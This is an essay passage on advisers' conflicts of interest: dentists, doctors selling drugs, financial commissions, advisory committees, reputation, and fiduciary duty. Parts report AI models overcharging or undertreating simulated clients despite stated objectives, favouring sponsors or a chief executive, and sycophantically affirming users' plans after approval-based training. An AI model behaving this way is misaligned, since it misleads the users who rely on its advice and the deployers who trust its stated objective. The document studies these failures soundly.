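In Erlei's last experiment, human experts could delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to the model. Each expert played some games in which the model was set to maximise the expert's earnings, and others in which the expert could choose the model's objective. The options included maximising the expert's earnings, maximising the combined earnings of expert and client, and making their earnings equal. Most experts delegated, and when they could choose the objective, a small majority picked one that took the client into account. Clients saw whether each expert had delegated, and some also saw the model's objective. The table shows the results with neither rule in force.

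| Model's objective | Could clients see it? | Clients who approached an expert | Share of maximum income achieved | Average client earnings | Average expert earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

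When experts could choose the objective and clients could see it, the share of clients who went to a selfish model fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who went to a model that maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. The experts did not know that clients might see their choices. If they had known, more might have chosen an objective that clients liked.

A visible objective can reassure a client because the expert sets it before meeting him. A human mechanic may intend to be honest but change her mind when she sees how little the client knows about cars. If a model actually maximises the expert's and client's combined earnings, the client can predict what it will do. For a client who needs a major repair, that repair costs 6 and is worth 10, while a minor repair costs 2 and does nothing, so the model will choose the major one whatever the mark-ups.

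This reassurance depends on the model actually using the stated objective. The researcher guaranteed that in the experiment, but a business could show its clients one instruction and give the model another. It might want to, because experts earned most when the model was selfish and clients didn't know (last row of the table). Erlei expects that, without regulation, clients would mostly treat such statements as claims that don't bind the business. An outsider would have to check which instructions the model was running and that the business hadn't changed them for a particular client.

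The model also has to follow the objective it is given. When Erlei told Claude to care only about fairness between expert and client, and clients could verify the repair, Claude still undertreated about half of those who needed a major repair. GPT-5.1 was more consistent over 16 rounds. When told to maximise combined earnings, it undertreated 3 to 13% of such clients, depending on the version.

An instruction to maximise combined earnings does not guarantee clients fair prices, though it may sound generous. Under liability, Claude overcharged clients 92% of the time with this instruction, because overcharging moves money from client to expert without changing the total. With the same instruction, GPT-5.1 often priced repairs so low that the experts lost money, and a real business would soon replace an instruction that had this effect.

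Finally, the instruction a client can read may not be the only influence on the model. Most models in the study of executives' bonuses favoured the chief executive despite instructions to be objective.

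## Taking the adviser's stake away

A stricter rule than disclosure would let a dentist diagnose a cavity but require her to send the patient to another dentist for the filling. She would then earn the same whether or not he needed the filling, so he would no longer have to discount her advice because of the fee. In the cheap-talk model, her bias b would fall to zero, and she would have no reason to exaggerate or be vague.

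Governments have tried to remove advisers' stake in their advice by stopping doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, banning commissions for financial advisers and keeping experts with industry ties off public committees.

### Doctors who sell drugs

In much of East Asia, doctors used to sell patients the drugs they prescribed. Taiwanese patients received drugs at about 97% of outpatient visits in the late 1990s, and unofficial estimates put doctors' profit at half of what they charged for the drugs. Research by Iizuka found that prescriptions in Japan varied with the doctor's mark-up on each drug (reviewed in *Credence goods in the literature*, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020).

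Experiments in China suggest that the profit itself affects what doctors prescribe. When undercover patients asked for antibiotics, 85% of hospital doctors prescribed them if they expected the hospital's own pharmacy to fill the prescription, compared with 14% if the patient said he would buy the drugs elsewhere. *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (Lu, 2014) found that doctors who expected a share of the patient's drug spending wrote prescriptions 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Lu attributes most of this gap to the doctors' self-interest.

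South Korea banned doctors from dispensing drugs in 2000. *Antibiotic use following a Korean national policy to prohibit medication dispensing by physicians* (Park, Soumerai and colleagues, 2005) compared about 51,000 cases of illness at 1,372 clinics before and after the ban. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so patients with viral illnesses usually don't need them. The share of these patients who received antibiotics fell from 80.8% to 72.8%, while the share of bacterial patients fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%. Doctors therefore cut back mainly on antibiotics that were usually unnecessary. But nearly three quarters of viral patients still received them, even though their doctors no longer profited from selling them.

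Prescribing later fell much further. Korean clinics prescribed antibiotics for 72.9% of acute upper respiratory infections in 2002 and 42.7% in 2013, according to *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016). The ban was already in force in 2002, so much of this second fall probably came from other policies, such as reviews of doctors' prescribing and public reporting of the results.

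From 2009, China let hospitals keep their pharmacies but gradually ended their profit on drugs, a markup of up to 15% on the wholesale price. Fang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, studied a county where the rule reached township health centres a few years before the larger hospitals. Relative to the hospitals, patients' drug spending at the health centres fell by 47%, but their spending on everything else rose by 32%, and their total spending hardly changed.

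The government fixed the prices of the other services, so the health centres must have provided more of them or switched to more expensive ones. Spending rose by about 35% on tests, bed fees and nursing, where doctors have a lot of discretion, and by only 7% on medical materials, where they have less. *Physician Agency in China* (2019) similarly reports that when doctors had to reduce drugs' share of spending, they raised other spending enough to keep the total the same, though only for insured patients.

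Removing the profit from one kind of recommendation can therefore move the bias to another. A dentist who no longer earned anything from fillings might start recommending more X-rays.

### Ways round the rule

Taiwan began separating prescribing from dispensing in 1997, but after doctors protested, it exempted any clinic with a licensed pharmacist on site. *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership* (Chen, Gertler and Yang, 2013) found that close to 40% of the clinics without a pharmacy then added one. Pharmacists' average monthly pay tripled in four years, from $625 to $1,870. A pharmacist's salary is a fixed cost, so the exemption was worth most to clinics with many patients.

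Clinics without a pharmacy did prescribe less after the reform. Chen and colleagues estimate that owning a pharmacy led doctors to prescribe 7.6% more drugs. As in China, doctors who lost their drug income also ordered more of the diagnostic tests they could still profit from.

Other clinics opened "next-door" pharmacies under the same roof to avoid losing the profit, according to Chen, Chou and Hwang. Some pharmacies belonged to a pharmacist on paper but to the doctors in reality. One estimate is that only 3.6% of clinics used such a pharmacy in 2000. That estimate includes only pharmacies that got at least 70% of their prescriptions from a single clinic, so it would have left out doctors whose pharmacies also served many other clinics' patients.

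The United States has had similar trouble with self-referral, in which a doctor sends patients to a laboratory or scanning centre that she partly owns. The Stark Law of 1989 bans this for patients on the public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid, but lets doctors provide the same services inside their own practices. Many practices responded by bringing them in-house. Medicare's spending on imaging grew an average of 13% a year, and more than two thirds of it was in doctors' offices.

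Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a 2010 study by Baker, which found that doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans after they acquired scanners and could themselves bill for the scans. Some may have bought a scanner because they expected to need more scans, so the increase may not all be overtreatment.

### What separation costs

The rationale for the exemptions in Taiwan and the United States is that a doctor who also runs the pharmacy or the scanner may coordinate care better, because she knows the patient's history and can see whether he follows the treatment. Chen and colleagues looked for such benefits and found none. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were no more likely to take their medicine as prescribed if the clinic owned the pharmacy, and ownership had no effect on preventable complications.

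However, drugs are an easy case, because a prescription contains nearly everything a pharmacist needs to know. A dentist who drills into a tooth may find decay that the X-ray didn't show, and a second dentist would have to learn about it from the first dentist's notes. The patient would also have to make two visits and pay for both. If the second dentist re-examined the tooth and disagreed, the patient still wouldn't know whether he needed the filling.

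Advisers may also need compensation for losing their stake. Taiwan raised its doctors' consultation fee by about 80 US cents a visit. In the first two cities to adopt the reform, drug spending fell by only about 38 cents a visit relative to cities that had not adopted it, and only at clinics without a pharmacist. The reform could still have improved patients' health by sparing them unnecessary drugs, but it was not a reliable way to save money.

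Secret payments are a worse problem. If the dentist who does the fillings secretly pays the diagnosing dentist for each referral, the diagnosing dentist again gains by recommending fillings. The patient is then worse off than before the rule, because he believes she has nothing to gain and trusts her accordingly.

### Overtreatment without a profit

Even a rule that removes every payment may leave a lot of overtreatment. In *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard*, Lagarde and Blaauw (2022) sent actors to 113 private doctors in Johannesburg who charge a flat fee that covers the consultation and any drugs. These doctors pay for the drugs themselves, so they have a financial reason to give patients too few. The actors described a cough lingering after a cold, a textbook case of viral bronchitis in a healthy young adult. Guidelines recommend only relieving the symptoms.

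On ordinary visits, 99% of the actors received at least one unnecessary drug and 71% received antibiotics. The doctors gave these drugs at their own expense. They had agreed to take part and knew that actors might come in the next six months, but only four later said they had suspected anyone.

Each doctor also saw a second actor, who let the doctor decide on the treatment and then asked for a prescription to take to a pharmacy. A doctor who agreed neither paid for the drugs nor profited from them, and Lagarde and Blaauw found no evidence that South African pharmacies pay doctors kickbacks. These actors were no more likely than the first to receive antibiotics, but their drugs were worth 37% more. The doctors recommended the same number of drugs but chose more branded products and fewer cheap generics. Many doctors handed over the drugs anyway, so the increase among those who wrote a prescription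 was probably larger than 37%.

Lagarde and Blaauw's main explanation is that a doctor who neither gains nor loses from a drug has no reason to look for a cheaper one. They can't rule out that some doctors took the request as a sign that the patient wanted better drugs, or prescribed what they expected pharmacies to stock. But none of these explanations requires the doctor to profit.

The antibiotics are harder to explain, because the flat fee gave doctors a reason not to supply them. Most private doctors in South Africa who answered researchers' questions thought patients would not come back if they didn't get antibiotics. This is still a financial motive, but a rule about drug profits would not remove it. Private doctors also overprescribed antibiotics more often later in the day and less often in more thorough consultations, which suggests tiredness and haste contributed.

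### Financial advice without commissions

Financial advisers have often earned commissions from the companies whose products they recommend, so the client might not get a bill for the advice. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review two undercover studies of such advisers. Mullainathan and colleagues found that financial advisers generally preferred to recommend products that paid them well. Anagol and colleagues found that life insurance agents in India recommended a suitable policy as little as 5% of the time.

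At the end of 2012, the United Kingdom banned commissions on new investment advice, and advisers now charge their clients a fee. A review for the regulator two years later found that sales had fallen for products that used to pay high commissions and risen for those that had paid little or nothing. That is what we would expect if commissions had been biasing the advice.

But fewer people were getting advice. The Treasury and the regulator reported in 2016 that about two thirds of retail investment products were sold without advice, up from around 40% in 2011–12. The share of advice firms that wanted new clients to have more than £100,000 to invest rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. The ban may not be the only cause, because the same reform required advisers to get better qualifications, and several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers around that time.

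Clients had already been paying for advice through commissions taken from the charges on their investments, but a bill for several hundred pounds is harder to overlook. Someone with £10,000 to invest may reasonably decide that advice isn't worth that much. Like the dental patient who refuses every filling, he misses the good recommendations as well as the bad. Whether the ban helped him depends on how bad the advice was before, which the sales figures can't show.

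The Netherlands introduced a ban in January 2013 that also covers mortgages, which the British ban leaves out. A Dutch home buyer who wants advice therefore pays for it directly, commonly a couple of thousand euros. The fee gives people with simple finances a good reason to go without advice, but people who wrongly think their finances are simple may go without it too.

A fee can also give an adviser a stake in the advice. Many advisers charge a percentage of the money they manage, so they earn more if a client invests an inheritance with them than if he uses it to pay off his mortgage.

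### Experts with ties to industry

Public agencies often need advice from people who have worked for the companies being regulated, because those people may know the most about a new drug, for example. A committee can use recusal, in which a member with a stake in a decision sits out the vote. A stricter agency can keep such people off the committee altogether.

Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings, from 2001 to 2004, of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only about 1% of members recused themselves. When the researchers recalculated the votes without the conflicted members, the margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority stayed on the same side in every vote they could recalculate.

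In 2014, Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a larger study of the same system, covering 15 years and nearly 1,400 voters. Members with no financial ties voted for the company's product about 52% of the time. The figure was 63% for members whose only ties were to that company, and 76% for those who sat on its advisory board and had no ties to its competitors. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no bias in its favour.

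Companies may hire experts who already like their products, so the higher figures don't prove that money changed anyone's vote. The figures are still a good reason to recuse members with ties to a single company. Excluding everyone who has ever worked with industry would also remove the members with several ties, whose votes looked no more biased than those of members with none.

In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on which vaccines people should receive. He cited conflicts of interest, arguing that the committee had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. One of his examples was a 1998 vote in favour of a vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection. According to a congressional report from 2000, half of the members who voted had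 ties to companies developing such vaccines. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999 after reports linked it to bowel obstructions in infants. Kennedy also cited a 2009 inspector general's report, which found omissions in 97% of advisers' disclosure forms.

Medical societies and dismissed members replied that committee members already declared their interests and abstained from votes that affected them. The 97% figure also included advisers on other committees, and it counted any form with at least one omission. In August 2025, Genevieve Kanter, who had published earlier research on the drug committees under a different name, reported with colleagues that 43% of the vaccine committee's members had declared a conflict in 2000, compared with 5% in 2024.

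Kennedy's evidence was therefore much stronger against the committee of 25 years earlier than against the one he dismissed. If the recent declarations are accurate, almost none of the members he dismissed had a financial stake to remove. The forms may not record the loyalties people acquire in a career spent promoting vaccination, but that is an objection to the members' beliefs, and replacing them with people who hold the opposite beliefs would not make the committee neutral. Two of the eight people Kennedy first named as replacements had also worked for one side, as expert witnesses in lawsuits against a vaccine maker.

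### Separating an AI adviser from sales

For the man with the X-ray, full separation would mean a chatbot whose owner sells no dental treatment and takes no money from anyone who does. The chatbot also wouldn't book his appointment if its owner earned a fee for each booking. He would have to find a dentist himself, and would lose the convenience that is much of the appeal of an AI system that can act as well as advise.

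AI companies have made different promises about advertising. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it said the ads would be labelled, would be separate from the answers and would not influence them. It also said it would not give advertisers users' conversations or show ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The next month, Anthropic said its chatbot, Claude, would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

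Anthropic's promise removes the advertiser's stake, at least for as long as the company keeps its word. OpenAI keeps the stake but promises that it won't influence the answers. Taiwanese clinics that employed a pharmacist had a similar arrangement. Prescribing and dispensing were formally separate, but the doctors still received the profit and went on prescribing more. OpenAI's separation may work better, because the people who train a model need not share in the advertising income the way a clinic's owner shares in its drug sales. Users can't check whether they do, though, and in the flight-booking experiment a mild request in the system prompt was enough to make most models favour the sponsors.

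A chatbot with no advertisers still has an owner who wants people to keep using it. The South African doctors had nothing to sell beyond the consultation, but many feared that patients who went home without antibiotics would not come back. An AI company that trains its model on users' approval could produce the same kind of advice without intending to.

Separation works by ending a payment between the adviser and someone who gains from the advice. If an AI adviser's bias came from training, there is no such payment to end. The models that favoured a chief executive's bonus, for instance, gained nothing from it. Using one copy of a model to recommend a treatment and another to arrange it would not help either, because both copies would have the same training.

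A developer could apply recusal to a model by stopping it from advising on subjects where its training had biased it, but would first have to discover which subjects those were. A committee, by contrast, knows when to recuse a member because she has listed her ties on a form.

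## Reputation, and experts who say what is expected

A rule that removes an adviser's stake works only if someone has identified the stake. Reputation seems to avoid this problem. A dentist who wants to keep practising in the same town has a reason to give good advice, whatever else she wants. Patients who discover that her advice was bad will leave and warn their friends, even if they don't know why she gave it.

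The economist Bengt Holmström described how employees whose ability nobody knows yet work hard to produce good results, because employers judge them by those results. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) call this the discipline effect in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, a study of the US central bank. The effect is stronger when outsiders can see results clearly. It is also stronger for newcomers, because one more result hardly changes anyone's opinion of a person with a long record.

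Patients often can't tell whether they needed a filling, so an unnecessary one doesn't harm the dentist's reputation. In the credence-goods experiment of 2011, letting clients recognise experts did not reduce undertreatment. But reputation can also distort advice, even when the client learns the outcome and the adviser has no stake in the client's decision. An adviser who wants to look competent may do best by telling the client what the client already believes.

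### Why the expected answer is safer

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse an adviser who cares only about her reputation for being well informed. She receives private evidence and reports to the client, who later sees what happened and revises his opinion of her. Unlike the biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, she doesn't care what he does with her advice.

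Suppose an investor thinks a company is 90% likely to meet its profit target. He consults an analyst who is equally likely to be good, with evidence that is right 90% of the time, or poor, with evidence that is right half the time. Neither knows which she is, so both expect her evidence to be right 70% of the time. This time, it suggests the company will miss its target.

Out of 100 companies like this one, 90 will meet their target and 10 will miss it. Her evidence will point to a miss for 27 of the 90 that meet it and 7 of the 10 that miss it. So when her evidence points to a miss, the company still meets its target in 27 of 34 cases, or 79%.

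If the investor believes that she reports her evidence honestly, a correct prediction raises his estimate of the chance that she is good from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to 17%. Her expected reputation is 54% if she predicts that the company will meet its target and 26% if she predicts a miss. She therefore predicts success, as she would have if her evidence had pointed to success.

An investor who understands this will ignore her, although her evidence would have been useful to him. An honest report would have raised his estimate of the risk of a miss from 10% to 21% if her evidence was unfavourable, or lowered it to under 5% if it was favourable. If he planned to sell at any risk above 15%, an unfavourable report would have led him to sell. She can't solve the problem by adding a caveat. If she says that her evidence pointed to a miss but that she still expects success, he will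 judge her by the evidence, which will probably turn out to be wrong.

The same reasoning gives a general condition for honest reporting. Let q be the client's initial confidence in answer A, and r the adviser's expected accuracy. If her evidence favours B, the relative chances of A and B are q(1 − r) and (1 − q)r. She gains equally from being right about either answer, so she reports the more likely one. She will report B only if (1 − q)r is at least q(1 − r), which simplifies to r ≥ q. She therefore withholds her real view when the client is more confident in A than in her accuracy. In the example, he is 90% sure of the company and expects her to be right 70% of the time. She would report honestly if his initial estimate were between 30% and 70%.

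This is a serious weakness because clients most need to hear contrary evidence when they feel sure. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that, on average, nobody benefits from the lost information, including the analyst. Once the investor realises that she would have predicted success whatever her evidence showed, he learns nothing about her ability from a correct prediction, so a good analyst can't prove herself.

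When the evidence can take any value on a scale, complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium, even if the client has no strong opinion. In typical cases the adviser moves her report towards what he expects, because an extreme forecast makes her look poorly informed. In an earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen found that she can credibly communicate the direction of her evidence but not its strength. For example, she can credibly tell the client that profits will be higher than he thinks, but not how much higher.

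Advisers who know how good they are may instead exaggerate. If the client expects them to report their overall opinion, a more extreme report can make them look more able, because able experts tend to hold more extreme views. A bold forecast is therefore not proof of honesty. The basic prediction did fairly well in a laboratory test. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but also saw some behaviour that the standard theory doesn't predict.

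### Following a colleague or a boss

A client's expectations may come from another adviser. Suppose the investor is 60% confident in the company and asks two analysts of the same kind, one after the other. The first reports honestly, since 60% is below 70%. If she predicts success, his confidence rises to 78%, which is above 70%, so the second analyst will agree with the first whatever her own evidence shows. The investor therefore learns nothing from the second opinion.

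David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this kind of herding in 1990. They also assumed that good advisers tend to receive the same evidence, even when it is misleading. An adviser who is wrong along with everyone else then loses less reputation than one who is wrong alone, because good advisers could have made the same shared mistake. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that advisers have a reason to conform even without this assumption.

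In both models, the client eventually learns the truth. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies employees whose bosses have to judge their work subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model simply. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for part of a design. He has a rough estimate, and an employee can produce a better one if she works at it. If nobody will ever know more than these two estimates, he can reward her effort only by paying her according to how close her estimate is to his.

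A boss can pay an employee more the closer her estimate is to his own. This works if she has no idea what he thinks, because her honest estimate is then also her best guess at his. But suppose her research gives a figure of 80 and he mentions that he expects about 100. She now earns more by reporting 90, and he may take the smaller gap as a sign that she has worked hard. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without such incentives, since an employee on fixed pay has less reason to work hard but also less reason to agree with her boss.

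### Looking unbiased, and working in public

An adviser may worry about looking biased instead of looking ignorant. Suppose a town's previous dentist was notorious for unnecessary fillings, and an honest dentist has replaced him. She may tell a patient who needs a filling to wait, because recommending it would make her look like her predecessor. Stephen Morris analysed this kind of problem in 2001. If the dentist cares enough about her future reputation, she won't recommend a filling, whatever she sees. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello note in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (2026) that in models of this kind, advisers who care enough about their reputation communicate no information.

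Watching an adviser more closely can encourage such behaviour, as Andrea Prat showed in 2005. A fund manager whose investors see only her returns does best by choosing the investments she thinks will pay most. If they also see every trade, she has to consider how each one looks, and she may avoid an unusual trade that her evidence supports. Letting clients see only the results is therefore safer than letting them see the advice as well, at least when advisers are unsure of their own ability.

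### How analysts get promoted

Brokerages employ security analysts to forecast companies' profits, and the companies soon publish the actual figures, so reputation should work better for analysts than for dentists. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they recorded which analysts moved to more prestigious firms, such as Goldman Sachs, and which to less prestigious ones.

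Accuracy helped analysts' careers. Extremely accurate forecasters were about 52% more likely to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones about 62% more likely to move down. But when Hong and Kubik held accuracy constant, analysts who often forecast higher profits than their colleagues were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Optimistic forecasts help a brokerage sell shares and win business from the companies that issue those shares. Accuracy mattered less to an analyst's career, and optimism more, when she covered a company whose share issue her firm had handled. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s.

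Optimistic analysts may have had other qualities that brokerages liked, so these figures don't prove that optimism earned them promotion. If it did, the analysts were protecting their reputation with their employers rather than with the investors who relied on their forecasts. An adviser's reputation helps her client only if the people who decide her future want the same thing from her as the client does.

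There is also evidence that analysts have reason to stay close to the consensus. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At the same level of accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus. They made fewer such forecasts than experienced analysts did, as we would expect if they knew this.

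### When the Federal Reserve published its debates

Staff at the US Federal Reserve had taped the meetings of its interest-rate committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that transcripts had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish them, and to publish future transcripts after five years. Greenspan had told Congress he feared publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

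Hansen and colleagues compared what 19 members said in the four years before and the four years after the change. Each meeting begins with a discussion of the economy, for which members prepare statements, followed by a less scripted discussion of what to do about interest rates. The table covers the second discussion. Its last column shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed.

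| | Average change after publication | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | +17% (may be chance) |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

Members gave longer speeches and questioned each other less. The averages may exaggerate this, because Fed staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and could have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues also found that newcomers became less likely than veterans to dissent. Editing should have affected everyone's remarks, so this difference is better evidence that members were protecting their reputations. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already found that members disagreed with the chairman less often once they knew that outsiders would read the record. Some members may have had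 their arguments before the meeting, when they weren't being recorded.

Publication also seems to have made newcomers prepare better. When discussing the economy, they quoted more figures and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up more of their topics. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was probably at least as strong as the pressure to conform. However, a member can influence what a committee talks about without improving its decisions.

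Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether the recommendations got better. They fitted a statistical model to the committee's deliberations from 1970 to 2008, then calculated how often members would have recommended the right policy with and without concern for their reputations. They did the same for secret and published debates. Concern for reputation led to more mistakes in booms and fewer in recessions, and moderately improved recommendations overall. Publication also improved recommendations overall, although it reduced dissent.

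The main reason was that members suppressed their usual preferences for higher or lower interest rates to look competent and unbiased. In Morris's model, the wish to look unbiased can silence an honest adviser, but on this committee it seems mostly to have restrained biased ones. The estimates depend heavily on the model behind them, because nobody can directly observe which interest rate would have been right. That model assumes that some members are experts who always know the right policy.

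### How approval trains a yes-man

Language models face something like the yes-man's incentive during training. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They use the second model's scores to train the first to give answers that score highly.

This process rewards accuracy when the raters can check an answer. When they can't, they are in the same position as Prendergast's boss, and an answer close to their own opinion will probably look better to them. Users often include their opinion in the question, so the model doesn't have to guess it. For example, someone who writes that his tooth feels fine and asks whether he really needs a filling has shown that he would rather not have one. Training can strengthen a model's habit of agreeing whether or not the model wants approval in the way an employee wants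 a rise.

Where a computer can check the result, as in arithmetic, a developer can reduce the problem by rewarding correct answers instead of approval.

People flatter one another too, so a fair measure of AI sycophancy needs a human comparison. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* in 2026 that language models were more sycophantic than people. But most of their human answers came from Reddit, a discussion site whose users are unusually argumentative. Maier, Wong and colleagues made a closer comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) by giving human and AI advisers similar instructions and the same task.

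Each participant had a chance to win £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided alone. The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of adviser they had. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
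|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% |
| Challenged the plan | 0% | 3% |
| Participants' rating of sycophancy | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Participants' rating of trustworthiness | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Average words per conversation | 525 | 65 |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

Participants noticed that the AI adviser agreed with them more, and they still trusted it more. Agreement was probably not the main reason for that trust. The AI adviser gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often, and participants' trust in it correlated much more strongly with how rational they thought it was (0.80) than with how sycophantic (0.22). But they didn't seem to hold the agreement against it. With both kinds of adviser, people who perceived more sycophancy were less likely to feel that the adviser was manipulating them.

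The 87% figure should be read with some care, because a language model classified the conversations and counted advice that merely built on the person's plan as affirming it. The AI adviser also wrote eight times as much, so it had more chances to affirm something. And a person who wants to keep most of a prize isn't making a mistake that an adviser should correct.

A smaller test gives clearer evidence that the model adapted its advice to the user. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier, Wong and colleagues think the model accommodated each user's point of view.

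The advice had no detectable effect on behaviour. People who decided alone gave £30.40 on average, and the differences between the three groups could all be due to chance. The study tested only one model and one decision, about which many people already had a view. People who know less about the question may be more easily influenced.

### Whether a model has a reputation to lose

If a user discovers that a chatbot gave him bad advice, his experience is evidence about the advice other users will get, because copies of the same model share the same training. Together, those copies also answer far more questions than any dentist could. In principle, a model could therefore have a much more informative record than a human adviser.

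Each chatbot user sees only his own conversations. An analyst who tells one client that a share will rise and another that it will fall may be caught if the two clients talk. A sycophantic chatbot can agree with two users who hold opposite views, and neither has any reason to look for the other. The company that runs the chatbot may have records of both conversations, but for many questions it won't know which user got good advice.

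The record also covers only one version of the model. A developer may replace that version within months with one trained differently, and keep the product name. Users who trust the new version because of the old one are like patients who trust a dental practice after the dentist who earned its reputation has retired. Their trust has some basis, because the same management may choose good replacements, but they know less about the new adviser than they think.

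With an AI adviser, the lasting reputation belongs to the company, which can lose customers over bad advice and can retrain or withdraw a model that gives it. Holmström's employee works hard because she expects to benefit from the reputation she earns, but the model has no obvious reason to protect a reputation that its replacement will inherit.

But a company that wants to protect its reputation will pay most attention to what its users notice. If users notice that its chatbot agrees with them and trust it anyway, the company has little commercial reason to make it more critical. Brokerages similarly influenced their analysts' advice when they favoured optimistic analysts.

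Better models could reduce the pressure to agree, at least on questions whose answers users eventually learn. In the investor example, an analyst with an expected accuracy of 95% could have contradicted him even though he was 90% sure. A chatbot with an equally good record could do the same, if that record came from the version he was using and from similar questions.

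## Fiduciary duty and liability

A court can make an adviser compensate the clients she has harmed, whereas a bad reputation only drives away future ones. Courts apply their strictest standard when the adviser is a fiduciary, as a lawyer is to a client or a guardian to a child.

### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary owes her client care and loyalty. Care means putting proper effort and skill into the client's problem. Loyalty means giving up chances to profit at the client's expense. If she has a conflict of interest, she must get rid of it, or at least disclose it and let the client decide whether to accept it. If she breaks these duties, she can be liable for the client's losses.

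In an ordinary sale, each side looks after its own interests. A car dealer isn't allowed to lie about the mileage, but he doesn't have to mention that he earns more on this car than on others. The buyer could ask for a contract that protects him, but only against problems he had thought of. A duty of loyalty also covers problems he didn't foresee, which helps a client who knows too little to write the right terms.

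*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares fiduciary duty with the weaker suitability rule that many American brokers worked under. Suppose two funds would both suit a retired teacher, but one charges her 0.2% a year while the other charges 2% and pays the broker a commission. The suitability rule allows the broker to recommend the expensive fund, whereas a fiduciary's duty of loyalty requires the broker to recommend the fund that is better for the teacher, regardless of commission.

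### The newsletter that bought before it recommended

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). Capital Gains sent a monthly investment newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960, the firm bought a company's shares shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment. Each time, the price rose within days of the newsletter's release, and the firm sold its shares at a profit. It did not tell subscribers about the purchases or the sales.

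The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, asked the courts to make the firm disclose its trading. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that any of them had lost money. The firm said its advice was honest because it believed the shares were sound.

The Supreme Court ruled for the SEC, with one judge dissenting. Congress had recognised investment advisers as fiduciaries, so the SEC did not have to prove intent or loss to get its order. An adviser who plans to sell within days has a reason to pick shares that will jump when 5,000 people read about them, instead of shares that will do well over ten years. This incentive may influence him without his noticing. The judges declined to determine whether it had, quoting an earlier decision that "the motives of man are too complex" to separate.

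The law can already deal with an adviser whose intentions nobody can observe. The SEC won its case by showing when the firm had bought, recommended and sold securities. But it was asking only for disclosure, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a suit for damages can require more proof. Subscribers who read the disclosure would still have had to work out how far to discount the advice.

### How a client enforces the duty

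If the retired teacher discovers how much her fund has been charging, she can complain to a regulator or take the broker to arbitration or court. In arbitration or court, she can demand the broker's emails, notes and commission statements, which she would probably not see otherwise. The arbitrator or judge compares what the broker did with what a careful and loyal adviser would have done. In lawsuits over retirement plans, for example, clients have pointed to high fees, poor returns and a narrow choice of funds. If the broker loses, she may have to compensate the teacher, and a regulator can fine her or take away her licence.

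Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that even a failed complaint can cost an adviser a lot. The duty can therefore influence an adviser before anyone complains. It can have this effect even if the teacher learns that her broker is a fiduciary only when she complains.

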